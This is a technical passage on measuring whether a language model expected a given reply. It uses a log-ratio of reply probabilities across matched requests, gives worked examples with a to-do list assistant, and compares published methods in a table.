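An engineer who claims that the to-do list assistant expected a particular message should have evidence from before the message arrived, because activations recorded afterwards may only show how the model represented what it had just read. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible replies meet this condition, since the engineer can save them before the software responds.

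The evidence should also change when the situation changes. If the model gives success the same probability after a request for 31 January as after one for 31 February, it has only a generic prior. The two requests should be as similar as possible, because comparing 31 February with 5 March would not show whether the model responded to the date being impossible or to the number 31.

A change in one probability is still not enough. An odd request may make the model less certain about everything, which would lower the probability of any common reply. The engineer therefore needs a control message that is equally generic but suits a different situation. With requests $c_1$ and $c_2$ and messages $x_1$ and $x_2$, a suitable measure is

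$$D=\log_2\frac{p(x_1\mid c_1)\,/\,p(x_2\mid c_1)}{p(x_1\mid c_2)\,/\,p(x_2\mid c_2)}.$$

Factors that depend only on the message, such as how common its wording is, cancel in $D$, as do factors that depend only on the request. A model with only a generic prior therefore has a $D$ of zero, and the engineer doesn't have to choose a background model.

For example, suppose the requests are for Thursday and Friday, and the messages are "Task added for Thursday" and "Task added for Friday", which are about equally common. If the model gives the matching day 0.90 and the other day 0.01 in each case, $D$ is 13 bits. This is strong evidence that the model expected the software to repeat the requested day, but no evidence of a situational expectation of success, because both messages report success. To test for that expectation, the engineer has to compare success and error messages after valid and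 invalid requests. With the earlier figures for 31 January and 31 February, and a probability of 0.03 for an error after the valid date, $D$ is 5.6 bits.

The published methods each meet part of this standard.

| Method | Prediction made beforehand by the model under test | Changes the situation | Control for generic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to a model of distorted data | No, uses separate density models | No | Partly, through the background model |
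| Ratio of base to fine-tuned model | Yes, if the fine-tuned model is in use | No | Partly, through the base model |
| Persuasion score | Yes | Yes | No |
| V-JEPA's prediction error | Yes | No, changes the outcome | Yes, a matched video |
| Altered activations before a word | Yes, the experimenter changes the earlier state | Yes, by intervention | Partly, patterns for unrelated words |

No published monitor appears to meet all three conditions for the inputs of a deployed model. The altered-activation experiment comes closest, but it is a laboratory test that requires a known word and access to the model's activations. $D$ is much easier to calculate because it requires only the probabilities of chosen messages after chosen requests. An engineer could test thousands of these request-message pairs before deployment to find out which features of a request the model uses.

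Judging individual inputs while the system is running is much harder. A monitor could rerun the model on perhaps 20 altered versions of each request and use the average probability of the message as the background. That would take many times more computation, and someone would have to choose alterations that matter. This method would work best for unusual messages, such as an error after an impossible date, where the gain can be large. For an ordinary success message with a background probability of 0.95, the gain cannot exceed about 0.07 bits. The monitor could show that the model generally distinguishes valid requests from invalid ones, but it would provide almost no evidence that the model did so for that particular request.
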